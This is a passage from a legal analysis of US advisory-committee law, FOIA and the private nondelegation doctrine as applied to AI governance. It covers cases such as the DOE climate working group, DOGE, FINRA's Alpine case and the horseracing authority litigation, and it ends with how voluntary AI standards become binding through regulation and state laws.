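Plaintiffs usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge an agency's final actions. The Act suits challenges to a panel that a department has created, because the department is an agency and its decision to set up the panel is arguably final. It did not work against the AI commission, because McFadden held that a body that can only make recommendations has no "substantial independent authority" and is not an agency under the Act, even though FOIA's broader definition covered it. The Supreme Court has also held that the President is not an agency under the Act, so plaintiffs who object to a presidential council need to sue a department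 or official that helps run it.

The alternative is mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a duty. The plaintiff has to show a clear right, a clear duty and that no other adequate remedy exists. EPIC met the last condition because its other claims had failed. Mandamus is harder to get when it is unclear whether a group is a committee, since the official can argue that the duty was not clear.

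Plaintiffs also need standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. This is fairly easy to show in secrecy cases, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that being refused a request for information FACA makes public is enough. Groups such as EPIC therefore send a request before they sue.

Standing is harder to establish when plaintiffs complain that a committee is unbalanced, since any committee leaves out almost everyone. Two people who sued over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had applied for seats on it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lentini v. Department of Government Efficiency*. In the Project Meridian case, POGO points to its defence-budget specialist, William Hartung, and says nobody on the panel represents its point of view.

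Judges also disagree about whether courts can decide if a committee is balanced. In 1989 consumer groups challenged a food safety committee that had no consumer advocate, and lost in the D.C. Circuit. One judge thought FACA gave courts no usable standard, and another thought the membership was balanced enough. In 2020 a trial judge ruled against a federal commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. PCAST has one university scientist among its thirteen members, which puts its balance somewhere between that of the two committees.

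### A climate panel that broke the law

The most complete recent test of the committee law began in 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five people to write a report on climate science. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report 22 times when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Neither agency told the public that the group existed until months after it started work. The Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) sued in August, alleging that the Energy Department had chosen all five members for their scepticism about climate science.

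Wright disbanded the group the day before the government's reply was due. His lawyers then argued that the case was moot. The only other defence they offered for the department was a federal regulation that exempts groups "assembled to exchange facts or information" with officials.

Judge William Young (2025) rejected that defence in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* by comparing two older cases. In the 1975 case, FACA did not apply to a White House programme that brought in entirely new people every two weeks to exchange views with officials. In the 2006 case, it did apply to a group the Forest Service had assembled solely to draft an ecological assessment, even though the agency had told the group not to recommend anything. Young thought the climate group was much more like the Forest Service group. The climate group's report argued for a different approach to climate policy,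 and he said that calling it a mere literature review "borders on sophistry".

Young nevertheless refused an emergency order. The plaintiffs wanted the group's records before public comment on the EPA's proposal closed on 22 September. Young agreed that commenting without them was an injury, but not an irreparable one, since the plaintiffs could still challenge the EPA's final decision in court. This is a narrow view of the purpose of openness, since a litigant who gets the records later has to persuade a judge to undo the decision.

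In December the government stopped contesting the breach, and Young ordered it to produce the records. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), one political appointee had written to the members about a "new (interim/rushed) deadline from EPA". Another email said that the EPA wanted the document to be "DOE-branded" (DOE is the Department of Energy). The groups have since put more than 100,000 pages online, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Records of Trump Administration’s Illegal “Climate Working Group” Available Online* (2026).

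The plaintiffs wanted more than records, and their *Plaintiffs' Brief on Remedies* (2026) asked Young to cancel the group's creation and the department's transfer of the group's report to the EPA. It also asked him to order the report off the department's website and to stop the department from giving the group more work. The last request addressed a real possibility, because one member had told Politico that officials had asked the same team to write the next National Climate Assessment, a major federal report.

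Young gave them much less on 30 January 2026. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that he declared the group subject to FACA but found that releasing the records had remedied the plaintiffs' injury. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that it had violated the act. The report was still on government websites that day.

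The EPA soon abandoned the report anyway. In its final rule, the agency said it would not rely on the report "for any aspect" of the decision, according to E&E News' *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback*. It cited "concerns raised by some commenters" in a footnote, as E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* noted, and based the repeal on legal arguments instead. So the public did affect the advice, mainly through scientists' criticism of the published report. The National Academies had also concluded that the evidence of harm was stronger than in 2009. The lawsuit probably made the report look riskier to defend, but it is hard to say by how much.

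### Why the advice often survives

Some courts have gone further than Young. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the government from using a scientific panel's report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, because officials had ignored FACA. In 2019 a judge in Montana barred the Interior Department from relying on a committee's recommendations about royalties for coal, oil and gas. In the policing case the judge eventually let the report come out, but with a notice that the commission had broken the law.

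Judges often grant only a declaration and the release of some documents, for understandable reasons. A court cannot make an official forget advice he has heard. The committee has usually finished by the time the judge rules, and banning a report that is already public may seem pointless. The agency that uses the advice may also differ from the one that broke the law, as in the climate case.

Suppose a department secretly asked engineers from three AI companies to write a test for dangerous capabilities, and put the test into a proposed regulation. If a small developer sued and the case went like the climate case, the developer would probably get the engineers' emails, but perhaps after the comment period had closed. The test would stay in the regulation unless the developer or someone else persuaded the agency to remove it. The emails would still be useful in a later suit against the regulation,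 especially if they showed that the agency's published reasons were not the real ones.

This gives officials a fairly weak incentive to comply. A department that breaks FACA gets its advice sooner and from people it likes, and risks an embarrassing judgment some months later. The strongest deterrent is the possibility that a judge will bar the use of the advice, because the department would then have wasted its time. Judges who treat disclosure as a full remedy remove most of that risk.

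### DOGE and Project Meridian

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump created DOGE, three sets of plaintiffs sued, arguing that it was an advisory committee without a charter or balanced membership. A judge combined the cases. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*, two of the sets had withdrawn by May 2025, and Judge Jia Cobb refused the remaining plaintiffs' request for early access to evidence.

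The government moved to dismiss the case in April 2025, arguing that the plaintiffs had not described a group with a fixed membership that gave collective advice, and that a court order would intrude on the President's power to consult advisers. It later added that Elon Musk was a presidential adviser and so counted as a government employee. Cobb had still not ruled on the motion by 22 July 2026, after the 4 July deadline Trump had set for DOGE's recommendations.

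The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, filed a separate suit in March 2025 over the DOGE teams inside federal departments. Judge Randolph Moss let the group first obtain records under FOIA, which it used to write a more detailed complaint a year later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Interior*. The two sides finished their written arguments over dismissal in May 2026, and the judge had not ruled by early July.

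Plaintiffs in such cases need internal records to prove that a group is a committee, but FACA entitles them to those records only if the group is one. Moss's approach gets around this problem but adds a year.

FACA was also a poor fit for challenging DOGE, because it governs advice and critics mostly objected to what DOGE's staff did inside the agencies. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1988 that a body with substantial power of its own cannot be an advisory committee. If they were right, FACA stops applying to outsiders once they move from advising to deciding, and a challenger has to argue instead that the Constitution required them to be properly appointed.

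Project Meridian looks much more like an ordinary committee. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned it in a memorandum of 30 September 2026, asking technologists, business leaders and others to study future battlefields and propose "actionable solutions" for new weapons. POGO's Scott Amey says the Pentagon is trying to present the project as "some kind of contractor-like service", but he thinks the memorandum contradicts that (Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026)).

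A 1990 D.C. Circuit decision gives the Pentagon's argument some support. The court held that FACA did not cover a panel of food experts advising the Food and Drug Administration, because a private contractor, not the agency, had set up and managed the panel. The Pentagon could rely on that case if a contractor chose Project Meridian's members and ran its meetings, though Hegseth's own memorandum makes it harder to believe that one did.

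The timing favours the Pentagon, because the panel's final recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, 87 days after the groups sued on 2 November. The climate plaintiffs waited 171 days for their judgment, although a lapse in government funding caused some of that delay. The Meridian plaintiffs also asked the court to stop the Pentagon from accepting or acting on the panel's advice while it breaks the law. That is probably their most valuable request, because a February order to publish the charter and papers would come after Hegseth had the recommendations.

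### The unpublished framework for AI models

Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article on model licensing describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Because the White House would not publish the framework it discussed with companies in August, developers that were not consulted may have trouble finding out what officials expect.

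The watchdog group that sued in September 2026 is seeking records of this arrangement under FOIA. Its chances depend partly on whether the records are held by the Commerce Department or by White House advisers, whom FOIA generally doesn't cover.

In March 2025, in CREW's suit for DOGE's records, a federal judge found that DOGE's central office in the White House probably had enough independent authority for FOIA to apply. He later allowed CREW to demand documents and testimony about what the office did, and the government went to the Supreme Court. On 6 June 2025 the Court paused those demands, held that they went too far in seeking the content of DOGE's recommendations, and told the appeals court to narrow them. Three justices disagreed. The Court did not decide whether DOGE was an agency, but its order made it harder for a plaintiff to find out. Anyone who sought the Super Intelligence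 Force's files would face the same problem.

Even an agency that FOIA covers can withhold some records. Companies could object, often rightly, to the release of confidential business information, such as test results for an unreleased model. Officials can also protect internal discussions. But in a 2001 case about water rights, the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to letters from Native American tribes, because the tribes were outsiders pressing their own interests against those of competitors. By the same logic, the Commerce Department should have to release a company's email asking for a weaker test, with any confidential details blacked out. The public would probably learn more from such emails than from the framework itself.

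### A dinner, a working group and PCAST

Three groups, two of them hypothetical, show how the rules apply to AI companies. In the first, the President invites eight chief executives to dinner and asks what worries them about AI. In the second, the Commerce Department invites two engineers from each of six AI labs to meet every two weeks and draft a framework for testing models. The third group is PCAST.

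| | Dinner | Working group | PCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it together | The President | The Commerce Department | The President |
| Membership | A guest list for one evening | The same twelve engineers each time | Named members |
| Task | None | Draft a testing framework | Advise on science and technology |
| Kind of advice | Each guest's own views | A joint draft | Joint reports |
| Does FACA apply? | Almost certainly not | Very probably | Yes |

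The dinner resembles the White House programme of 1975, in which officials met a new group of people every fortnight. The guests' power doesn't change that, nor does the President doing what one of them suggests the next morning. The committee law could, however, reach monthly dinners at which the same eight people agreed on proposals.

The working group resembles the climate panel and the Forest Service's drafting team because a department created it with a fixed membership and one purpose. Calling it a technical exchange, or telling the engineers not to make recommendations, probably wouldn't exempt it from the committee law. A smaller developer could ask for the group's papers and, if the department refused, sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. It could also complain that the group was unbalanced, since engineers from large labs might write tests that only large labs could afford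 to run.

But the department could get nearly the same draft without a committee. It could ask each lab for separate comments and have its own staff combine them. It could wait for the Frontier Model Forum to produce a draft on its own initiative, or pay a contractor to choose and manage the engineers. Or it could put officials in charge and give the engineers seats without votes, although it is less certain that *Cheney* would protect a department. The first option makes officials do some of the drafting, but under the others the same engineers could write the same text in private.

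FACA clearly covers PCAST, but the public may not be able to watch all of its work. The Super Intelligence Force wants a report from PCAST on AI risk, and a 1983 case suggests that a subgroup could draft it in private. President Ronald Reagan's commission on government waste had created task forces, and the courts held that FACA did not cover them. The task forces reported their findings to the commission, which discussed them and advised the President.

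PCAST could similarly ask a task force of employees from its members' companies to prepare the AI risk report, then debate the draft in public before sending it to the White House. If the council adopted the draft with hardly any discussion, a plaintiff could argue that the task force was the real adviser, but would have to prove it. Without that proof, people at the open meeting could read the draft's section on "model control and accountability" without learning which company's staff had written it or what they had taken out.

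## How much official control a private AI regulator would need

The committee law applies only when outsiders advise. If a private body can make a developer wait, pay a fine or withdraw a model, the private nondelegation doctrine applies instead, and the dispute is about how closely a federal agency must supervise the body. Judges largely agree about rules that a private body only proposes, but they disagree about enforcement. The rulings most relevant to AI involve a Utah brokerage and racehorse trainers.

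### The plans of 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. The AI labs would pay for the body, which would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

Within a week Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. AI companies and Wall Street firms, which were worried about AI-assisted hacking, would help set the safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

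The officials had not settled how the body would test models, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet sold shares to the public. Bloomberg's sources also spoke of an "agency", which could mean a government agency or a private company like FINRA. The private nondelegation doctrine would apply only to the private company, but a government agency's leaders would need proper appointments.

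According to Bloomberg, Hassabis's version would have independent technical experts review the models under federal oversight. Government agencies and the national laboratories would help write tests for areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, as did Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are usually bitter rivals.

Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The President can order agencies to work with a private body, but requiring developers to join one, as Hassabis wanted, would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

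The companies then went ahead without the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of late September, the companies had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

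The White House and some of the leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees it as a path towards self-regulation and, in many ways, a positive step.

Official control therefore shrank considerably between July and September. As a result, the September plan is the safest constitutionally but the least able to stop a developer that disagrees with it.

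### How FINRA works

FINRA's power starts with a federal law that requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels therefore has to leave the business. No law yet requires AI developers to join a similar body, and anyone with enough chips can train a model without asking permission. Congress would have to decide which developers must join. Some would stay out of reach, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, which unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American ones, in the same week as Hassabis's proposal. A US regulator would mostly have to work through the American companies that host such a model.

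To change a rule, FINRA files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the securities laws, even if the commissioners would have written it differently. If the SEC misses its final deadline, the rule counts as approved. The Supreme Court did not have to rule on this kind of automatic approval in the telephone fund case, because the FCC had acted first. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also repeal or rewrite any FINRA rule later.

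Suppose a broker overcharges a customer. FINRA's staff can demand the broker's records and testimony, and FINRA may bar a broker who refuses. The broker cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, because a federal appeals court held in 2002 that it did not apply to questions from a private regulator. A panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, then decides the case. The broker can appeal to another FINRA body, the National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The broker normally does not have to pay a fine while the SEC considers the appeal, but a bar or an expulsion takes effect unless the SEC agrees to postpone it.

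The SEC can also enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors, as FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) notes. It rarely needs to use the last two powers, but they have become important in court.

### Alpine Securities and the timing of review

In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, had misused customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees. The panel ordered the firm's expulsion and told it to stop the conduct at once. Alpine appealed inside FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold but left the order to stop in force. FINRA then accused Alpine of ignoring that order and began a fast-track case that could have expelled it immediately. Alpine sued over the fast-track process, arguing among other things that a private company was using government power.

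In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine immediately. The judges thought Alpine was likely to win on the narrow point that FINRA may not expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the merits. An expelled broker has to close, so by the time the SEC ruled in its favour, it might have no customers or staff left. The SEC could have postponed the expulsion but had no duty to. The court let FINRA's hearing continue because Alpine had not shown that the hearing would cause irreparable harm. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the hearing too.

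The D.C. Circuit's 2024 ruling concerned only expulsion, and it decided only what Alpine would probably be able to prove. A trial judge has since dismissed Alpine's broader challenge. The National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association (2026), which represents racehorse owners and trainers, overstated the ruling in citing it to the Supreme Court as a finding that a private regulator may not suspend people before a government agency has reviewed the case. But the court's reasoning does seem to fit any penalty that a later reversal cannot undo.

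### Who writes and who enforces the rules of horse racing

In 2020 Congress copied the securities system for thoroughbred racing, which state commissions had regulated until then. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act recognised a private non-profit company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, and gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversight of it. The authority's board has five members from outside the industry and four from within it.

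The racing authority proposes rules on doping and track safety, which take effect only if the FTC approves them. The original act required the FTC to approve any rule consistent with the act and did not let it rewrite the rules. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the act down in November 2022 because it gave a private body "the last word" on federal law, as the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* recounts. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, in nearly the same words that govern the SEC and FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system, including the Fifth Circuit, have upheld it. The law on letting private bodies draft rules is therefore fairly settled, and a Congress that wanted AI companies to propose safety rules could copy the wording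 of the FTC's new power.

Enforcement works differently. According to FBT Gibbons, an arm of the racing authority tests horses without notice, investigates positive results and files charges. Trainers are responsible for what the tests find, even without proof that they knew about it. A trainer who contests a charge goes to arbitration and can then ask an FTC judge to decide the case afresh. After that, the trainer can ask the commissioners to review the judge's decision, and then a federal court to review theirs. Fines and suspensions can stay in force throughout unless the FTC postpones them.

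Few sanctions reach an FTC judge. Texas, which joined the trade association's lawsuit, told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the racing authority had issued more than 2,000 safety rulings and taken over 375 anti-doping actions since July 2022, SCOTUSblog reported. An FTC judge had reviewed sanctions in 13 cases, or roughly one in 180. Many trainers may have accepted small fines they deserved, but the figures also fit a system in which challenging a penalty costs more than paying it.

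### Why the appeals courts disagree about enforcement

After its telephone fund decision, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the racing cases, and they reached opposite conclusions. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the enforcement system in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the racing authority "yields to FTC supervision and lacks the final say", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court found enough public control in the FTC's powers to write the procedures that the racing authority's investigators must follow and to decide any disciplinary case afresh.

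The Fifth Circuit struck down the racing authority's enforcement system in June 2026. It objected that the authority could investigate, search property, issue subpoenas, impose fines and go to court "all without the FTC's say-so". In the court's view, reviewing a penalty later did not count as supervising the search that led to it. The judges also rejected the comparison with FINRA, because the FTC could not enforce the rules itself, remove the racing authority's directors or cancel its recognition.

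The two courts disagree about whether a power that an agency has not used counts as control. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC was in charge because it could make a rule requiring the racing authority to get its permission before taking a particular step. The FTC made such a rule for subpoenas and lawsuits in December 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), which adds that the racing authority had never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. The Fifth Circuit's worry therefore seems somewhat theoretical, at least for those two powers, though the racing authority can still inspect barns and take blood samples.

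The Sixth Circuit's approach fits better with the Supreme Court's view that an agency's approval counts even if the agency gives it freely. For AI, though, the Fifth Circuit has a point about timing. An examiner who inspects an unreleased model might copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or see research that is valuable to rivals. If the inspection was unjustified, an agency could later cancel any resulting fine, but it could not undo the disclosure.

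The horsemen's association wants courts to stop using supervision as the test. It argues from early American history that some functions belong to government alone, however closely officials watch the private body that performs them. On this view, private companies could run something like a bank for the government but could not search or punish people. The Sixth Circuit did not decide this question because both sides in its case accepted supervision as the test. If the Supreme Court adopted the association's view, Congress could not make a private AI regulator's fines constitutional by adding more government review.

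### Why it matters that the challengers attacked the whole law

In both cases the challengers brought a facial challenge, which asks the court to strike down a law in all its applications. Under Supreme Court precedent, a facial challenge fails if the law could validly apply in even one situation. An as-applied challenge is easier because the challenger only has to show that officials used the law unlawfully in one case.

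The Justice Department's example is a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse with a riding crop. The racing authority watches a video of the race and penalises the jockey. An FTC judge can watch the same video and reach a different decision. The government argues that in that case the racing authority has only made a recommendation, so at least one use of the law is valid and the facial challenge fails.

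The example is a good one, but it is convenient because nobody had to search anything to get the video. The Fifth Circuit objected that a private body can investigate without permission, and that defect lies in the law itself, whatever the facts of a particular case. The Sixth Circuit preferred to wait for a real case that raised the problem.

Some decisions about AI would resemble the crop rule. If a model failed a standard test, agency staff could rerun the test, provided they had access to the model and enough computing power. Other decisions would be harder to repeat. An examiner might spend three weeks on interviews and log files before concluding that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, and an agency reviewing that decision "afresh" would probably start from the examiner's notes.

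The difference also affects when and where a developer should sue. In a court that follows the Sixth Circuit, a developer that challenged an AI law on the day it passed would probably lose, and would have to wait until the regulator punished it. In the Fifth Circuit, it could win immediately. A developer based in Texas could sue in the Fifth Circuit, but the San Francisco labs are in the Ninth Circuit, which has not ruled on the racing law.

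By the end of August 2026, three petitions about the racing law were before the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and its allies had appealed the Sixth Circuit's ruling, and the government and the racing authority had each appealed the Fifth Circuit's. The Justice Department asked the Court to take the two Fifth Circuit petitions and hold Oklahoma's until it had decided them. The department supported private enforcement here, although it had declined to defend FINRA's structure in the Alpine case. In *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, D'Angelo (2026) thought the Court would probably take up the issue because the appeals courts had split. The Eighth Circuit, which upheld the law in 2024, had not yet ruled again in June.

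The Fifth Circuit paused its own ruling, so the act stayed in force in most states that have racing. A Supreme Court decision would be the best guide Congress could get for an AI regulator, but it might be limited. The justices could uphold the racing law only because some uses of it are valid, and Congress would learn little from that about a body that blocks a model's release.

### An AI body with four powers

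Suppose Congress makes every frontier developer join a private AI body and has the Commerce Department oversee it. The department can reject or rewrite any rule the body proposes, and can decide any penalty afresh if the developer appeals. The body proposes standards for testing models, reviews each model for 30 days before release and reports to the department, and investigates and fines developers. It can also block a release immediately, and the developer can appeal to the department afterwards.

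None of the four rulings below concerned software, so the entries are predictions.

| Power | *Consumers' Research* (Supreme Court, 2025) | Sixth Circuit (2025) | Fifth Circuit (2026) | *Alpine* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes test standards | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful; not at issue |
| Reviews models for 30 days | Probably lawful, as advice | Probably lawful | Doubtful if the body can demand access without the department's consent | Probably lawful, since the wait ends by itself |
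| Investigates and fines | Undecided | Lawful in general, though a particular case could fail | Unlawful unless the department supervises the investigation too | Undecided; safer if the fine waits for review |
| Blocks a release at once | Probably unlawful | Might survive a facial challenge; open in a particular case | Unlawful | Probably unlawful if the delay could ruin the developer |

How much power a 30-day review gives the private body depends on what happens when the 30 days end. If the developer may then release the model unless the department objects, the body has only given advice, and the delay comes from Congress. If the developer needs the body's signature, a private company holds a veto over the product. The body also has a veto in effect if it can restart the 30 days whenever its examiners want more information, because it can then delay the release indefinitely.

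The power to impose an immediate block is the hardest to defend because, as with Alpine's expulsion, the harm comes before any official has looked at the case. A large lab would probably survive a six-week delay to one model, and a court might treat that as an ordinary business loss, but the same delay could close a start-up with one model and two months of money. The law's validity could then depend on the size of the company that sued.

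But many people want an AI regulator to be able to block a model immediately. A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, so a block that waits for an appeal could come too late. The usual solution is to have the private body report the danger and an official sign the order. The FRONTIER Act does this by giving the Secretary of Commerce the decision to suspend a model. This arrangement needs one available official with authority to act, and it would remove most of the private nondelegation problem. The industry-wide slowdown in Hassabis's plan could work the same way, with the body recommending it and the government ordering it. If the labs agreed on a slowdown among themselves, that would raise antitrust issues.

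To satisfy the Fifth Circuit, Congress would probably have to give the department most of the powers that the SEC has over FINRA. The department should be able to bring its own case when the body declines to, and to remove the body's directors. Requiring the department's consent before the body demands documents or enters a developer's offices would be safer still. Fines should not take effect until the department has had a chance to review them. Congress could easily write these requirements into a statute, but each consent needs someone in the department who understands the request, and the main attraction of a private regulator was that the government did not have enough such people. Bessent's choice, the SEC, has the advantage of staff who already supervise a self-regulator, but their expertise is in securities and they would have to learn about AI.

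The way a regulator sets its fees could cause a separate dispute. The racing authority at first charged according to the prize money at stake in each state or track's races. Churchill Downs sued after receiving a bill of roughly $2 million, and in April 2026 a federal judge held that the formula was arbitrary. The authority now charges by the number of horses that start. An AI body would have to choose between charging by revenue, by computing power or by the number of models it reviews, and each formula would favour some companies over others.

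### When a purely private body comes under the doctrine

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their Standards Authority by agreement, the government delegates no power to it, so the private nondelegation doctrine does not apply. A member that objected to its expulsion would argue about the contract. The doctrine still would not apply if the White House task force gave its permission, because that would not oblige anyone to obey the Authority.

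A later act of government, most clearly a statute, could change the legal position even if the body's rules stayed the same. If Congress required every frontier developer to hire an auditor certified by the Standards Authority, the three companies' private list would determine who may audit their competitors. A court would then ask who could overrule the list. Congress could avoid most of the problem by letting an official license the auditors and treat the Standards Authority's certificate as evidence.

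An agency could cause the same problem less openly. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If the department announced that it would lift such restrictions whenever the Standards Authority certified a model as safe, it would still formally decide each case. But if it had bound itself to follow the certificate, a developer could argue that the private body was making the decision.

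A procurement rule is less risky, because the government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. The Defense Department has begun to require cybersecurity certificates from some contractors, and private assessors issue many of them. An agency could similarly buy AI only from companies with a certificate from the Standards Authority. A developer without one could still sell to everyone else. A legal challenge would become stronger if the government used its purchases to control how a company treats its other customers, or if so many buyers copied the rule that developers needed a certificate to stay in business.

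The doctrine does not apply to contracts among private companies. A cloud provider could refuse to host uncertified models, and an insurer could refuse to cover them. Those refusals might hurt a small developer more than a government fine would, but the developer would have to seek a remedy under antitrust law.

The federal doctrine about who may hold Congress's or the President's power does not govern state legislatures, so California could in principle give a private certifier a role that Congress could not, though the state's own constitution might forbid it. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court applied a strict test when it struck down a law that gave regulatory power to a private foundation for eradicating boll weevils, a cotton pest. The federal guarantee of due process also binds the states. In 1928 the US Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance under which a home for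 the elderly poor needed the consent of neighbouring landowners, who could refuse for selfish reasons or for no reason. A state law that let the largest AI labs veto a competitor's model would have much the same flaw.

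## When voluntary AI standards become binding

A company that ignores a private technical standard normally breaks no law. Mueller and Yoo consider this freedom a defining feature of standards, since companies adopt them mostly because of market pressure. But a legislature, agency, customer or judge can attach consequences to ignoring a standard, and the engineers who drafted it may then have written something close to law.

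How close a voluntary AI standard comes to being binding depends on the legal consequences of following or ignoring it. If a regulation incorporates a standard by reference, an agency can penalise anyone who departs from it. A safe harbour protects companies that follow a standard from some kind of liability, but doesn't require anyone to follow it. Under the EU's presumption of conformity, a company that follows a harmonised standard doesn't have to prove in some other way that it meets the law. A government contract can require a supplier to follow a standard, and a jury in a negligence case can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

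### How American agencies adopt private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private "voluntary consensus standards bodies" instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard anyway has to explain why to the White House budget office.

Under the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119, as revised in 2016, a consensus body must have an open and balanced process, with due process and a way to appeal. No single interest should dominate, and decisions need general but not necessarily unanimous agreement. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have trouble meeting this description unless people outside the labs had a real say in it. If it fell short, an agency could still use its standards, because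 the circular only prefers consensus standards, but the agency could not cite the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 as a reason for doing so.

The 1995 act also doesn't prevent the government from writing AI safety standards itself, as the advocacy groups demanded in September, but an agency needs a reason for doing so. A good reason might be that the companies that wrote the private standard would have to meet it themselves.

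To incorporate a standard, an agency names it in a regulation, usually after public comment, and the Director of the Federal Register must approve the reference. Federal regulations contain thousands of these references, on subjects ranging from pipelines to infant bath seats. Each reference covers one particular edition, which remains the law until the agency amends its regulation, even if the standards body publishes a new one. This rule keeps officials in charge, which helps under the subordination test, but it also delays updates to the law. A dangerous-capability test written for 2026 models may reveal little about models released in 2029.

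### Paying to read the law

A federal statute allows incorporation by reference only if the text is "reasonably available" to the people it affects, which doesn't have to mean free. When the Office of the Federal Register revised its rules in 2014, it declined to require free online copies and instead told agencies to explain how people could get the text. Many standards bodies offer a read-only version on their websites and sell other versions. A mother sued for free access to the federal safety standard for bath seats, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed her case in 2021 because she had filed it too late.

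Carl Malamud's non-profit, Public.Resource.Org, put hundreds of incorporated standards online without permission. ASTM International, which publishes standards for materials and products, sued along with two other standards bodies. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the D.C. Circuit ruled that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use under copyright law. The judges thought that people needed the exact text of rules that bound them, and that the standards bodies had not shown much lost revenue even though the copies had been online for years.

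The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. A company that sold copies, or someone who posted an edition that no agency had adopted, would therefore have a weaker defence.

The standards bodies' financial objection to free copies is reasonable, since sales help pay for their work. If free copies eventually reduce sales, the bodies will presumably depend more on membership fees, and in AI the members who can pay most are the large developers.

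### State laws that reward a framework

In 2018 Ohio tried a gentler way to encourage companies to follow standards. A company sued by customers over a data breach has a defence if its security programme "reasonably conforms" to one of the recognised frameworks, which include several from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Some state AI laws use similar language.

| State law | Operative words | What they do |
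|---|---|---|
| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) | "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | A company that follows the framework and finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence. |
| Colorado, AI act as first passed (2024) | "the latest version" of NIST's AI risk framework, together with ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | A company that finds and cures its own violation has a defence. |
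| Montana, Right to Compute Act (2025) | "considers guidance and standards in the latest version" of NIST's AI risk framework, or a comparable document | A company whose AI controls critical infrastructure must have a risk policy that takes the framework into account. |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | A large frontier developer must publish how it approaches this. |

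Texas's defence is narrower than the term "safe harbour" suggests, because following NIST's profile doesn't excuse a violation that a customer or the attorney general finds first. Colorado's legislature postponed that state's AI act in 2025, before any company could use the defence it contains.

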